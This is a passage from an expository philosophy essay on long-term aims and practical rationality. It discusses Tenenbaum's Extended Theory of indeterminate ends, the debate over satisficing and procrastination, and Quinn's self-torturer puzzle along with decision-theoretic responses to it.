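The theory doesn't determine which plan she should choose, however. Mintoff comes closest to an answer with an analogy to a triathlon. An athlete who treated the swim, the cycle and the run as separate races would exhaust himself in the swim. If he aims for a good overall time, he has a reason to hold back in each. Mintoff thinks that a career and a family can form a single aim in the same way. He concedes that they have no common measure like the triathlete's minutes, but relies on the fact that people make such comparisons every day without being able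 to say how. Bratman can't settle the choice either. Even after the young man has chosen his mother, the value of following through may not make the two options any easier to compare.

Little could accept all this, since his account allows a traveller to choose a heading and hold it until a set date, but I think he needs to add that commitment. A person whose goals mostly agree, or who can easily undo her choices, can probably manage with a few values and alertness to opportunities. When her goals conflict and each takes years of unbroken effort, she also needs a medium-term strategy that she will not reconsider every time she feels torn. If the plan turns out badly, she will have lost three years, but she could easily lose as many by switching every year.

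## Philosophical arguments about open-ended aims

Even a careful plan leaves much of a long-term goal undecided. Marta wants to conduct a professional orchestra, but she hasn't settled how good the orchestra has to be or how old she can be when she gets it. In *Precis of rational powers in action* (2023), Sergio Tenenbaum calls an aim like this an indeterminate end, one that does not fix in advance exactly what counts as achieving it. Writing a good book is another, because the writer starts without knowing how long or how good the book must be. Tenenbaum thinks nearly everything people do has an end of this kind. The article summarises his 2020 book *Rational Powers in Action*, which sets out the Extended Theory of Rationality, an account of how to pursue such ends over time.

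### Judging a pursuit as a whole

Like expected-utility theory, Tenenbaum's Extended Theory covers only the choice of means, not what people should want. But expected-utility theory starts from a person's preferences at a given moment and ends with a choice at that same moment, while the Extended Theory starts and ends with actions in progress. For example, someone is making a cake, and therefore she is making the batter.

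His main principle is that a person who pursues an end must take some sufficient means to it, meaning steps that together are enough to achieve it. A second principle follows, that if she realises she can't achieve two of her ends together, she must give up or modify at least one, since she can't take sufficient means to both. On this theory, she may choose which one to change.

Actions take time, so the Extended Theory assesses them over time. If someone wrote a book between 2010 and 2020, whether she did so rationally depends on what she did throughout those years. In another example, a man daydreams on the subway until he reaches his stop. He could have marked a student's paper, read a novel or moved to a slightly better seat. By the standard of maximising utility, he risked falling short of the ideal every time he failed to consider one of these options. A decision theorist would excuse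 him, since nobody has the mental resources to maximise all day. On the Extended Theory he needs no excuse, because he was riding the subway to get to work and he got there. His ends also don't determine exactly how he should trade one against another, such as whether it is better to read 3,182 novels in his life or to read 3,181 and do slightly more work.

The theory still allows some preferences. A person who wants a house will prefer bricks to straw, because the end itself makes some houses better than others. If one of two hikes is better for every end she has in hiking, she should take that one. She may also have given one end priority, as a football fan does when he leaves a match to comfort his child. Like Little's compass, these preferences rule out Marta's cruise ship but don't settle the choice between conducting and her father, unless she has given one of them priority.

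### The cake and the radio

Most actions have gaps. A woman baking a cake turns on the oven, whips the eggs, listens to the radio for a minute and then measures the flour. She is baking the cake the whole time, although listening to the radio doesn't help make it. Baking still limits what she can do in the gaps. If a friend rings to ask for help moving house, she says she can't come because she is baking.

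Suppose she enjoys the radio so much that at every moment she would rather go on listening than return to the flour. One more millisecond of listening will not ruin the cake, and she has no exact standard for how good it must taste or when it must be ready. So she always seems to have a good reason to listen a little longer. But if she acts on that reason every time, the eggs will collapse and the afternoon will end without her having made a cake.

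Tenenbaum concludes from this that rationality must permit her to stop listening even while she would prefer to go on. If it required her always to do what she most preferred at the moment, she could never finish the cake. He also concludes that rationality requires her to use this permission at some point, since she will fail if she never does. It can't specify exactly when, because stopping a moment later would have done just as well.

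Tenenbaum's earlier essay *Acting and satisficing* describes Mary, who wants to run a marathon and also loves to sing. Skipping one run to sing is unlikely to affect her chances of being ready, but if she skips every run, she will never be ready. If she trains without a break, she will fail in her end of singing. Tenenbaum therefore assesses her from two perspectives. From the punctate perspective, which concerns a single moment, she may either do what she most prefers or work on her long-term end. Longer projects require her to use this permission many times. The extended perspective concerns whether she did enough over the whole period.

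### Rational at each moment, irrational overall

This leads to what Tenenbaum calls the nonsupervenience thesis, the claim that whether an agent is rational over an interval does not supervene on whether she is rational at each moment in it. One thing supervenes on another if the first can't differ without some difference in the second. For example, two bakers might both start the afternoon by the radio. One gets up after half an hour and bakes her cake, while the other listens until bedtime. Neither is irrational at any moment, but only the first is rational over the afternoon as a whole.

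The argument for the second baker runs as follows:

1. She keeps the end of baking a cake all afternoon.
2. At every moment she prefers to go on listening.
3. There is no last moment for getting up, such that if she gets up then she can still bake an acceptable cake, and if she waits an instant longer she can't.
4. So at no particular moment must she get up, and each moment of listening is permissible.
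5. By listening all afternoon, she fails to take sufficient means to an end she never gave up.

Once it is clearly too late for a cake, she might as well keep listening, so she doesn't make the mistake in the later moments either.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose she were baking for a competition, the cake were due at six, and the work took exactly two hours. Then she would have to get up at four. If she stayed in her chair, she would be irrational at four o'clock, and we could find her mistake without looking at the whole afternoon.

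Tenenbaum allows that there may be an exact last moment, as long as the baker can't know when it is. This version is easier to attack, because a decision theorist can treat the unknown moment as a risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the last moment is equally likely to fall at any time between 60 and 120 minutes from now, that a cake is worth 60 to her, and that each minute of radio is worth 0.5. If she gets up after *t* minutes, where *t* is between 60 and 120, her expected total is

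$$0.5t + 60 \times \frac{120 - t}{60} = 120 - 0.5t$$

This falls as *t* rises. She loses nothing by listening for the first 60 minutes, so she should get up at that point. Every minute she stays after that is a mistake she makes at the time.

But the calculation needs an exchange rate between cake and radio, and on the Extended Theory her ends may not determine one. The dispute is therefore about whether a rational person must have such a rate. If so, there is usually a best time to stop, and anyone who stays longer makes a mistake at that moment. Otherwise, the thesis is hard to avoid. His main argument against an exact stopping point uses Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who accepts money for a long series of barely noticeable increases in pain.

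Little suggested that an agent might be rational at every step and irrational overall, but did not say how. Part of Marta's story shows one way this could happen. She did not have to study a score or write to an orchestra on any particular evening, and in fifteen years she did too little of either. Her contract renewals fit this explanation less well because each took up a whole year, long enough for her to notice what she was losing.

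### Why good enough is enough

Simon recommended satisficing to people who can't work out the best option, but Tenenbaum defends it even for agents who can work out anything. He starts with a man who buys shoes in the second shop he visits. A friend points out that Toronto has dozens more shoe shops, and that one of them probably has a nicer and cheaper pair. The man replies that the pair he bought is good enough.

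That seems reasonable, but a maximiser can reply, as economists did to Simon, that the cost of further search must be counted too. A variation on the house sale seems to support this reply. A seller may reasonably accept $150,000 when she could probably get more by waiting. But if a buyer offered her a choice between $150,000 and $160,000, she would be foolish to take the lower offer just because it was good enough. A maximiser can also allow for satisficing when someone's preferences are incomplete.

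Tenenbaum wants a justification that doesn't depend on maximising, and he finds it in open-ended aims. A baker who can calculate everything instantly and without effort might look for the best combination of listening to the radio and baking a cake. Whenever she picks a time to stop listening that leaves her an acceptable cake, one more millisecond would give her more radio and the cake would still be acceptable. No stopping time is best, so more intelligence wouldn't help her find one. She has to stop at a time that is good enough for both the radio and the cake.

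This argument still requires her to choose the better option when only one end is at stake. If an excellent car has the same price as a fairly good one, and the choice doesn't affect her other ends, she should buy the excellent car. Satisficing becomes necessary when several ends compete for the same time and each could always take more of it. A singer, for example, never finishes singing in the way a runner finishes a marathon.

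One could still try to find a best option by asking how strongly she wants each thing. He replies that the requirement to take means to one's ends doesn't imply a rule to follow desires in proportion to their strength, which is a further claim about what to pursue. This is a fair reply to someone who appeals to raw intensity of feeling, but it is less convincing against someone who thinks the baker could, on reflection, say how much radio she would give up for a better cake. The case for satisficing with unlimited powers therefore depends on the same premise as nonsupervenience, and anyone who believes in an exact best stopping time will reject both.

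### Rules of work

A perfectly rational novelist would not need a timetable, because she would write on enough days to finish an acceptable novel in time and take the others off. She would be using what Tenenbaum calls practical judgment, the ability to pursue an indeterminate end over a long period when nothing determines which steps to take on which day. Most people have too little of this ability, so they adopt intermediate policies, which are rules that guide their daily work toward the end. These policies are one kind of medium-term strategy.

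The novelist might decide to write at least 2,000 words a week, or 300 words a day. The two quotas are almost the same, since 300 words a day comes to 2,100 a week. With the weekly quota, she can spend Tuesday with a friend and catch up on Thursday. The daily quota rules this out, but it makes it harder for her to fall far behind. A stricter policy protects her better against mismanaging her time but leaves less room for her other ends.

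A quota helps because it partly makes up for the novel's lack of a deadline. She could skip writing on any one Sunday and still finish the novel eventually. But if she has written only 500 of her 2,000 words by Sunday evening, she can see that she has to write now or break her rule.

People can go wrong with intermediate policies in two ways. One is inflexibility, the vice of someone who can only work under very strict rules. If she never leaves home between nine and seven on Wednesdays, she can't go out then to enjoy a fine March day, or do anything else that requires leaving home. The more common vice is procrastination, a failure to carry out the means to an open-ended aim. A strict timetable doesn't necessarily cure it. A writer can sit at her desk from nine to seven, with only a couple of official breaks, and still write almost nothing, because within those hours there is again no particular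 minute at which she has to type.

Many accounts of procrastination blame a tendency to give too much weight to immediate effort and discomfort. Tenenbaum accepts that people have this tendency but thinks the structure of open-ended aims would make procrastination hard to avoid even without it. For example, someone reading posts online can always correctly judge that reading one more won't affect her career, and this would be true even if she cared about next year as much as about today.

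On his view, policies don't need a special norm of stability like the one Bratman proposes. The novelist is simply pursuing the end of writing 2,000 words a week, and she must take the means to it, as with any other end. Reconsidering or making an exception is irrational only if she does it too often.

### Pursuing what one may not achieve

The journal Philosophical Inquiries (2023) published a symposium on the book, in which several philosophers raised objections and he replied. One group of objections matters a great deal for long-term goals. In its basic form, the theory assumes that the agent knows of means sufficient to achieve the aim, as a competent baker does. Sarah Paul points out in *Rational powers and inaction* (2023) that people with difficult aims, such as a competitive career, often know of no such means.

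Tenenbaum answers that uncertainty changes what the agent is doing. During the pandemic he set out to travel to Rio de Janeiro, then realised he didn't know whether he could get there and back on the dates available. From then on, he could at most be trying to travel there. Trying is an end in its own right, and some ways of trying are better than others. Other things being equal, someone trying to do something will prefer the means more likely to succeed.

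Paul doubts that people who are trying see their aim this way. Someone who really tries to finish a marathon aims to finish, not merely to do her best, and will think she has failed if she drops out. The runner also rules out an all-night party before the race because it would stop her finishing, whether or not it is compatible with trying. Paul adds that the theory treats uncertainty and error inconsistently. A thirsty man who drinks petrol because he believes it is water seems to reason well. The book suggests that the theory can allow for his false belief with a small change of wording. If so, it is unclear why a person who is merely unsure must have a different end.

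Tenenbaum (2023), in *Rational Powers in Interaction*, replies that a false belief doesn't change the guidance an agent has, since she still takes the means she believes sufficient. But he can't find a rule that works when she is uncertain. Requiring her to take the means most likely to succeed is too strict, because it ignores her other ends. Requiring only some means that might succeed is too lax, because someone who wanted a house could comply by chatting to a rich stranger who might buy her one. He concludes that trying to do something must be a different action from doing it, with its own principles, and concedes that those principles need much more work.

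In *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence* (2023), John Brunero tests this answer with two versions of an example. In the first, Patty chairs a philosophy department and wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. She knows that blackmail would work, but she refuses on principle and lobbies a committee instead, which may not work. She has rejected the only means she knows to be sufficient, yet she does not seem irrational. The theory can agree if her end is only to try to get the hire, because lobbying is enough for trying. In the second version, she only has to collect some paperwork from Mathematics Hall, but she lobbies instead because she has a phobia of the building. By the same reasoning, she is only trying to get the hire and is therefore rational, which Brunero thinks is the wrong result.

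Tenenbaum replies that it depends on the phobia. If it takes away her control, she is neither rational nor irrational. If it makes her believe that the building is dangerous, the fault is in her belief. If going there would be so unpleasant that she has made staying away one of her ends, he accepts that she is instrumentally rational, and thinks any theory should accept this. The difficult case is when she believes she ought to go but doesn't. He admits misgivings about how his theory handles people who act against their own judgment.

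Brunero also worries that the ban on incompatible ends would lose its force, because a person can try to do two things she can't achieve together. Tenenbaum welcomes part of this, since a person may sensibly apply to both a philosophy department and a law school for the same year when her chances at each are low. That is a good result for people like Marta, who have to apply for many posts they couldn't hold together.

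However, Marta has never known that she will become a conductor, so her whole career falls under trying, the least developed part of the theory. The argument about the radio still applies to her, because she can fail to try hard enough over fifteen years even if no single evening is to blame. The theory offers much less guidance on how much risk she should take, which is often the harder decision for her.

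### Intentions and abandoned ends

Brunero's other objection concerns people who have not yet acted. For example, someone decides to swim in a race tomorrow and knows that she must register online and that registration is about to close, but she doesn't intend to register. She already seems irrational, although she has taken no action for the theory to assess. The book treats an intention as an action with a gap at the beginning. Brunero objects that a gap needs something around it, just as a doughnut's hole is gone once the doughnut is eaten. He suggests letting the theory start from intentions as well as actions.

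Tenenbaum replies that if the swimmer has even turned down a party because of the race, she has already begun to pursue it. If she has done nothing at all, her incoherence may lie in her beliefs about what she will do. Brunero's amendment would do little damage to the theory, and it would cover a common failure in which a person decides to do something and never starts.

A more serious problem arises when people change their ends. Tenenbaum describes two cowards, Sticker and Shifter, who set out to find the Holy Grail and learn that a ferocious rabbit guards the path. Sticker keeps his end but spends his life taking a few steps forward and running back. Shifter decides that she never needed the Grail and goes home. Sticker violates the principle of taking sufficient means, but Shifter doesn't, because she dropped the end as soon as she refused the means. She could do the same whenever she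 met danger. Tenenbaum says that Shifter still falls short of ideal rationality, because cowardice limits the ends her will can pursue.

Paul asks whether the theory can justify criticising Shifter, since it is supposed to let people pursue whatever they like and Shifter may want a safe life. Being unable to pursue some ends can even be useful, for example to someone who would rob a bank if he had the courage. Paul thinks a norm against reconsidering one's intentions would better explain what is wrong with people who keep changing their ends. She also notes that people can avoid conflict among their ends by lowering their standards for all of them, which may look more like giving in to temptation than sensible satisficing.

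Tenenbaum compares cowardice to his own way of holding a pen. He grips it oddly and can't write legibly with a fountain pen. He can avoid writing badly by using other pens, but his ability to write is still limited. It would be limited even if he were allergic to ink pots and the limitation saved his life. The comparison explains how cowardice can be a defect even when it does no harm, but it doesn't help much in telling a cowardly change of mind from a sensible one. If Marta had given up conducting whenever an audition frightened her and taken it up again afterwards, she might never have broken a principle of the Extended Theory, but she would still have reached 37 without an orchestra.

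### Whether "do enough" can guide anyone

Erasmus Mayr, in *The action-guidingness of rational principles and the problem of our own imperfections* (2023), asks how the theory can help someone in the middle of a long project. He imagines wanting to read *War and Peace* during his summer holidays. Each time he wonders whether to read another chapter or go swimming, the theory permits either. It requires only that he read enough over the summer, which he can do only by reading at particular moments. He also discusses this problem in his review of *Rational Powers in Action* for the journal *Mind* (2024).

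Tenenbaum answers that "do it enough times" is all the guidance there is, and compares the situation to a first skydive. When the door opens, the instructor gives the jumper time to collect herself. She must jump before the plane moves on, but no theory could tell her exactly when to bend her knees. This guidance works well for the jumper because she can feel the time running out. A reader on the third day of a long holiday has no such signal, and will probably need a rule such as ten pages before breakfast.

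Mayr's second complaint is that the theory's principle can't guide people, because they can apply it only in hindsight. In the book, a writer begins a project by watching too much football. He sees that he will never finish at this rate, adopts some policies and completes a decent book. According to the theory, he was rational throughout. Mayr finds it more natural to say that he was irrational at first and then corrected himself. While he was watching football, the writer couldn't know that he would later find a method that worked, so he couldn't tell whether he was complying with the principle.

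Tenenbaum insists that the writer did nothing wrong with respect to the book, because he finished it in time through competent effort rather than luck. He may have failed in smaller ends, for example by staying at home to write ten pages and writing none. Mayr's position is stronger on the question of what the writer should have thought during the football weeks. Whether he finished is a good test of the whole pursuit, but he couldn't have known the result then.

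In his comment in Philosophical Inquiries, Mayr describes a reader who knows that he always puts off novels. The reader goes swimming in the first week instead of reading, although he will probably be no keener to read later. Then he breaks his leg, can't swim and finishes the book. He has achieved his end through his own reading, but he took a foolish risk by relying on his later self. Mayr suspects that the theory needs an extra principle against taking too great a risk of this kind.

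Tenenbaum thinks the existing principle already covers much of this. Once someone expects to keep putting off the work, carrying on as before is no longer a sufficient means to her end, and she must adopt a stricter policy. He is less comfortable with her having to predict her own future conduct as she would predict rain. If she gives up skydiving because she predicts that she will never jump, she seems to be using the prediction as an excuse, but it would be unrealistic to ignore her record. He is not sure that a theory of instrumental rationality should settle the matter.

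A person with a long-term goal can use such a prediction more safely by changing her methods before she changes her goal. After her second or third renewal at the opera house, Marta had some evidence of how she behaved each spring. She could have made it a rule to apply for three conducting posts every year, and then noticed within twelve months if she was failing to keep it. She could have done this without deciding that any one renewal had been a mistake, or that she would never leave.

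## The self-torturer and choices made in series

Tenenbaum's baker can always listen to the radio for another moment without spoiling her cake. The philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) had already devised a harsher case of this kind in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*. A man gives up comfort for money by agreeing to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body.

The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each setting adds so little current that he can't feel the difference from the one before. At the start of each week he may try different settings and compare them, and then the dial goes back to where it was. After that he can leave it alone or move it up by one. He gets $10,000 for each step up, and he may never move the dial back down.

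Every week he seems to have the same good reason to take the money, since he will feel no worse. But he can distinguish settings that are far enough apart, and the highest ones are very painful. If he accepts every offer, then after 1,000 weeks, or about nineteen years, he has $10 million and would gladly give it all back to return to 0. White (2015) points out in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that the pain need not be especially intense at any one moment to ruin his life, because it never stops.

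In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn compares the self-torturer to people who like to eat but also care about their appearance. White gives the example of a doughnut shop on the way to his train, where buying one more doughnut never matters much but buying one every time would.

Whole communities can get into the same difficulty, according to the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007, revised May 2025), she describes a community that values its health but also enjoys luxuries that pollute its surroundings with carcinogens. Another month of luxury does no significant harm, but decades of it do. Unlike the fishing boat owners, this community could harm itself even if all its members wanted the same things.

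### The preference cycle

If *a* ≻ *b* means that the self-torturer prefers stopping at *a* to stopping at *b*, his preferences are

$$1 \succ 0,\quad 2 \succ 1,\quad \ldots,\quad 1000 \succ 999,\quad 0 \succ 1000$$

Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. If the self-torturer's preferences were transitive, he would prefer 2 to 0, because he prefers 2 to 1 and 1 to 0. He would then prefer 3 to 0, and so on up to 1,000. Since he prefers 0 to 1,000, his preferences form a cycle, and he can't rank the settings from best to worst. No utility function fits them either, because it would have to assign each setting a higher number than the one before and also assign 0 a higher number than 1,000.

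Tenenbaum wrote about the puzzle with another philosopher, Diana Raffman, before he published his book. As Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), present it, the puzzle depends on three assumptions:

- Pain: the agent cares only about money and pain, and above some setting no amount of money would make up for the pain.
- Indistinguishability: he can't tell neighbouring settings apart by how they feel, so he has no reason to turn down the money for the next one.
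- Transitivity: his preferences can be reasonable even though they aren't transitive.

The second assumption can be weaker than Quinn made it. Elson notes in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016) that the puzzle would also arise if the man could feel each small increase in pain, as long as each one seemed worth accepting for $10,000.

The third assumption contradicts standard decision theory, which requires preferences to be transitive. The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump, which Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. In the encyclopedia's version, Alex prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each swap to a computer he prefers. He starts with C and $100, swaps C for B, B for A, and A for C, and ends with C again and $97. The self-torturer's preferences also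 lead him, through a series of trades he welcomes, to a position he would pay to leave, although nobody takes his money along the way.

### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice

Where someone in this position ends up depends on how she takes her later choices into account. A myopic chooser takes the option she now prefers, without considering what she will choose next. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and takes the step that leads to the best outcome she can reach given those choices. A resolute chooser adopts a plan at the start and carries it out even if she would later prefer to depart from it.

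Suppose the device has only settings 0, 1 and 2. A woman can't tell 0 from 1 or 1 from 2, but she can tell 0 from 2 and would not accept that difference for $20,000. So she prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and 0 to 2.

If she is myopic, she moves to 1 because she prefers it to 0, and then to 2 because she prefers it to 1. She stops there because the device allows no further steps, and she would happily return the $20,000 she has received.

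If she is sophisticated, she works backwards. At 1 she would go on to 2, so accepting the first offer would take her to 2. She prefers 0 to 2, so she refuses the offer and gets nothing.

If she is resolute, she can plan to stop at 1 and then stop there, with $10,000, even though she would rather have 2 when she gets there. But her preferences alone don't justify choosing this plan, because she considers each of the three stopping points worse than one of the others. She needs some other reason to choose 1.

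Temptation can produce the same pattern for a different reason. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes someone who likes to watch television during her coffee break. Before the break, she prefers one episode to none, and none to two, because two would leave her work unfinished. After the first episode, she would rather watch a second than stop, though she still prefers one to none. After the second, her original preferences return and she wishes she had stopped at one.

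The myopic viewer watches the first episode and then the second. The sophisticated viewer foresees that she would watch both and doesn't turn the television on, although at every point in the break she prefers one episode to none. The resolute viewer watches one and goes back to work. She can justify her plan by saying that she preferred it both before and after the temptation. The woman with the device can't say this, because her preferences never change and she never wants setting 1 most.

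With all 1,001 settings, sophistication can lead to odd results. Suppose the self-torturer prefers a lower setting to a higher one only if they are at least 300 steps apart. He would go on to 1,000 from any setting between 701 and 999, but he would stop at 700, because he prefers 700 to 1,000. Knowing this, he would go on to 700 from any setting between 401 and 699, but stop at 400. By the same reasoning, he would stop at 100. So he starts at 0, takes 100 steps and stops with $1 million. If the device had another 50 settings at the top, he would stop at 150 instead. He never goes near those extra settings, so it is hard to see why they should affect where he stops.

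### Keeping to a stopping point

Quinn's own solution is a form of resolute choice. The self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point before he starts and keep to it unless he learns something new. If he planned to stop at 300, wanting to go on to 301 when he gets there doesn't count as new information, because he could have predicted it at the start. Bratman agrees that he should keep to his plan, but for a different reason. If he drops it because the next setting looks slightly better, he will have the same reason to drop every later plan, and he can foresee that he will regret where this leads.

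David Gauthier, another defender of resoluteness, thinks people should compare whole ways of deliberating by their results and then act as the best one requires. When the time comes to keep a resolution, the agent asks whether she will do better by keeping it than if she had never made it. Without a resolution, the television viewer would have been sophisticated and watched nothing. Even after the first episode she prefers one episode to none, so she keeps her resolution and stops.

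*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* raises a problem for this argument. The best way of deliberating makes the viewer stop after one episode if it is judged by her preferences before the break, but lets her watch the second if it is judged by her preferences after the first. So Gauthier can't show that resoluteness serves her preferences best until he has decided which preferences count. The paper suggests that a passing preference may misrepresent what she cares about. If what she cares about stays the same throughout the break, it already gives her a reason to stop, and she needs no special theory of resolutions. This fits Marta's springs at the opera house if she wanted to conduct all along and another year at the piano only looked better when the contract was in front of her.

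This suggestion doesn't help the self-torturer, whose preferences are stable. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what is wrong with someone who plans to stop at 25, changes her mind when she gets there, and stops at 26. She feels the same and has an extra $10,000.

White objects that the self-torturer may never have made a plan. He might trust himself to stop before the pain gets too bad, but keep going to setting 1,000. He would not have broken any plan, but he would clearly have gone wrong. A defender of planning could reply that his mistake was not making a plan. White answers that a second man might also start without a plan but stop at a sensible point. The second man avoids the first man's main mistake without planning any more than he did.

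White therefore judges the self-torturer by the plans he could reasonably have adopted at the start, whether or not he adopted one. This explains what is wrong with ending up at setting 1,000. It gives less guidance to someone at 25 or 300, since many plans with different stopping points would have been reasonable.

People can also protect themselves by changing their situation. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast, and an employee can join a pension scheme that penalizes withdrawals. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed letting one act stand for many, which requires no outside help. After ten steps in ten weeks, the self-torturer might see the next step as a symbol of all the steps that could follow, and dislike it enough to stop. These methods may work well, but they don't settle whether taking the next step would have been a mistake without them.

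Andreou reports wide agreement, in the 2025 revision of her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that a plausible theory should imply that the self-torturer ought to stop. There is no such agreement about Kavka's toxin, which Gauthier and the philosopher Edward McClennen think a resolute person should drink. Bratman's view has also shifted, and his more recent work suggests that when people ought to keep to a plan against their current preferences, they may be under rational pressure to change those preferences. Andreou herself thinks rationality favours keeping earlier intentions only when people would otherwise defeat their own purposes.

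### Whether some step is already a mistake

Decision theorists deny that the self-torturer can reasonably prefer the next setting every time. Let *u*(*n*) be the value to him of stopping at setting *n*. The difference between the two ends of the dial is the sum of the differences made by the steps:

$$u(1000) - u(0) = \sum_{n=0}^{999} \bigl[u(n+1) - u(n)\bigr]$$

The left side is negative, because he prefers 0 to 1,000. A sum can be negative only if at least one of its terms is negative, so at least one step must make him worse off.

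Suppose that each payment is worth one unit to him and that the pain at setting *n* takes away *n*²/600 units. The total value is then *n* − *n*²/600. It rises to 150 at setting 300, falls back to zero at 600, and reaches about −667 at 1,000. He should stop at 300. If he takes one more step, he loses 1/600 of a unit, or about $17. The last step on the dial leaves him about $23,000 worse off, and all the steps after 300 together leave him worse off by the equivalent of $8.2 million.

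Tenenbaum and Raffman complain that calling the self-torturer's preferences irrational doesn't explain why they look so ordinary. In the example, they may look ordinary because his first mistakes are so small that he could hardly be expected to notice them, and because he makes them for the same reason that made the first 300 steps worthwhile.

This works only if even steps he can't feel add to his pain. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, whose argument Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss, propose a way to detect such increases. During a trial period, the self-torturer tries each setting many times in different orders and describes how it feels. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time, and the next one 96% and 4%. Since the first and last settings feel very different, some neighbouring settings must differ in this way. Arntzenius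 and McCarthy conclude that he should expect more pain at the higher of the two.

Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels at the moment. They argue that even if he would describe the settings differently at other times, that doesn't show he feels any difference now. This reply seems weak, because he is choosing a setting he will have to live with for decades. If it feels worse on slightly more of those days, he has some reason to avoid it.

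Elson defends decision theory by comparing the puzzle to the sorites, the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but if it never did, five grains could be a heap. Philosophers disagree about whether the boundary is indeterminate or merely unknowable, but most agree that one grain must sometimes make the difference. Elson thinks it is similarly false that taking another step for $10,000 is always worthwhile, even if nobody can say which step is the exception.

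He illustrates this with John, a shepherd who has ten hours to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path. A cairn takes exactly 15 stones, and John needs half an hour to move each one, during which he misses a television programme worth 4 units. The finished cairn is worth 200 units. He should watch television for two and a half hours and then work until nightfall, for a gain of 200 − 15 × 4 = 140. If it is vague how many stones make a cairn, it is also vague when he must start, but he still can't put it off for ever.

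Tenenbaum and Raffman had already rejected this comparison. They argue that the self-torturer asks at each step whether a little more pain is worth $10,000, rather than looking for the point at which bearable pain becomes unbearable. Elson answers that weighing pain against money can also produce a sorites. He accepts, however, that a self-torturer who has gone too far should still stop, because every further step makes things worse. The shepherd, by contrast, may as well watch television for the rest of the day once it is too late to build a cairn, as Tenenbaum's baker may as well go on listening.

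### The one-shot offer

Tenenbaum and Raffman's main reply to decision theorists is to consider one step in isolation. Suppose the device is already at 300 and the man gets a one-time offer of $10,000 to move to 301. They think he may reasonably accept, and that the same is true of any two neighbouring settings. They call this principle nonsegmentation. The money and the pain are the same as in the original puzzle, so if the step is reasonable on its own, the mistake must lie in taking too many steps. White thinks that anyone who rejects the principle is really denying that there is a puzzle.

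In their own solution, Tenenbaum and Raffman treat avoiding a life of pain as a vague project, like the baker's cake. The self-torturer must therefore stop at some setting, but no particular setting is required. Tenenbaum later generalised this idea in the Extended Theory.

A decision theorist can explain why the one-shot offer looks harmless at 300. In the example above, accepting it leaves him worse off by the equivalent of $17, which is too small a loss for anyone's intuitions to detect. This explanation is less convincing near the top of the dial. At 999, the same figures imply that he should refuse anything less than about $33,000 for an increase in pain that he can't feel. Refusing $30,000 might seem absurd to a man already in constant pain.

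The decision theorist could then ask what the self-torturer would accept for a single jump from 900 to 1,000, which we can suppose he would feel. On the same figures, the added pain is equivalent to a loss of $3.2 million, so he would refuse $1 million for the jump. But 100 steps at $10,000 each would take him to the same place for the same money. Tenenbaum and Raffman can agree that he should refuse the jump and still say that each step is reasonable, but only if they deny that the harm of the jump is the sum of the harms of the steps.

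They also use smoking to argue that the problem doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty about where to stop. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small chance of causing cancer and the smoker enjoys each one equally. His choice is then the same every time, so there is no tipping point to find. He always prefers to smoke the next cigarette, but he doesn't think a lifetime of smoking is worth the disease.

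A decision theorist must conclude that this smoker should not smoke even one cigarette. If each cigarette brings pleasure *b* and has a chance *p* of causing a loss *L*, the expected loss from *n* cigarettes is at most *npL*. If a lifetime of *n* cigarettes isn't worth it, then *nb* is less than *npL*, so *b* is less than *pL*, and a single cigarette isn't worth its risk either. Many people would find this too strict, but their reaction is poor evidence against it because people have poor intuitions about a risk of one in a hundred thousand.

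### Andreou's categories

Andreou agrees with Tenenbaum and Raffman that the self-torturer's preferences can be reasonable, but she thinks "good enough" is too low a standard for deciding where to stop. In the symposium on Tenenbaum's book in Philosophical Inquiries, she imagines that he finds setting 0 satisfactory and setting 20 great. If he stops at 0 because it is satisfactory, he seems irrational, since he could have had something great.

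Andreou distinguishes two ways of judging outcomes. People can compare them with each other, as the self-torturer does when he prefers setting 21 to setting 20. They can also place them in categories such as terrible, bad, satisfactory, good and great. The comparisons may form a cycle even when the categories don't. The lowest settings might be satisfactory because he is comfortable but no richer, the middle ones great because he is rich and in little pain, and the highest ones terrible. When no setting is best, Andreou counts one as acceptable only if it falls squarely within the highest category available. So if every option were either bad or terrible, a bad one would be acceptable.

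On this account he can stop at 20 although he prefers 21, and he must not end up at 1,000 when he could have had something great. Andreou's account therefore requires neither an earlier plan nor an exact best setting. People can also apply her standard to long-term goals. Marta could hardly have said whether eight years at the opera house would be worse for her career than seven, but she could have asked whether another year would still leave her with a good chance of conducting.

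Andreou thinks people can be held to a higher standard when their options don't form a cycle. Tenenbaum describes Larry, who can't rank being a professional footballer against being a stay-at-home father. Larry buys a ball and net for $200, changes his mind ten minutes later, and now needs a $200 DVD on fatherhood. Tenenbaum says Larry isn't irrational unless he changes his mind so often that he runs short of money. Andreou disagrees, because Larry could have been a stay-at-home father and kept the $200 he spent on the ball and net, and nothing in his preferences prevented him from choosing that from the start. Marta does something similar, and loses much more, if she keeps switching between a distant conducting post and her father.

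### Budolfson's criticism

The most detailed recent criticism comes from Mark Budolfson, who is sympathetic to standard decision theory. His *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (2024) responds to Andreou's 2023 book *Choosing Well*, which develops her idea of categories.

He first argues that decision theory can explain the categories without any new principles. At the start, another $10,000 benefits the self-torturer more than the extra pain harms him. As he gets richer, each payment matters less, until the extra pain outweighs it. The best setting is the one just before that happens, and the great settings are those around it. Economists use the same reasoning to find the best level of pollution, where the benefit to society of one more unit no longer exceeds the harm.

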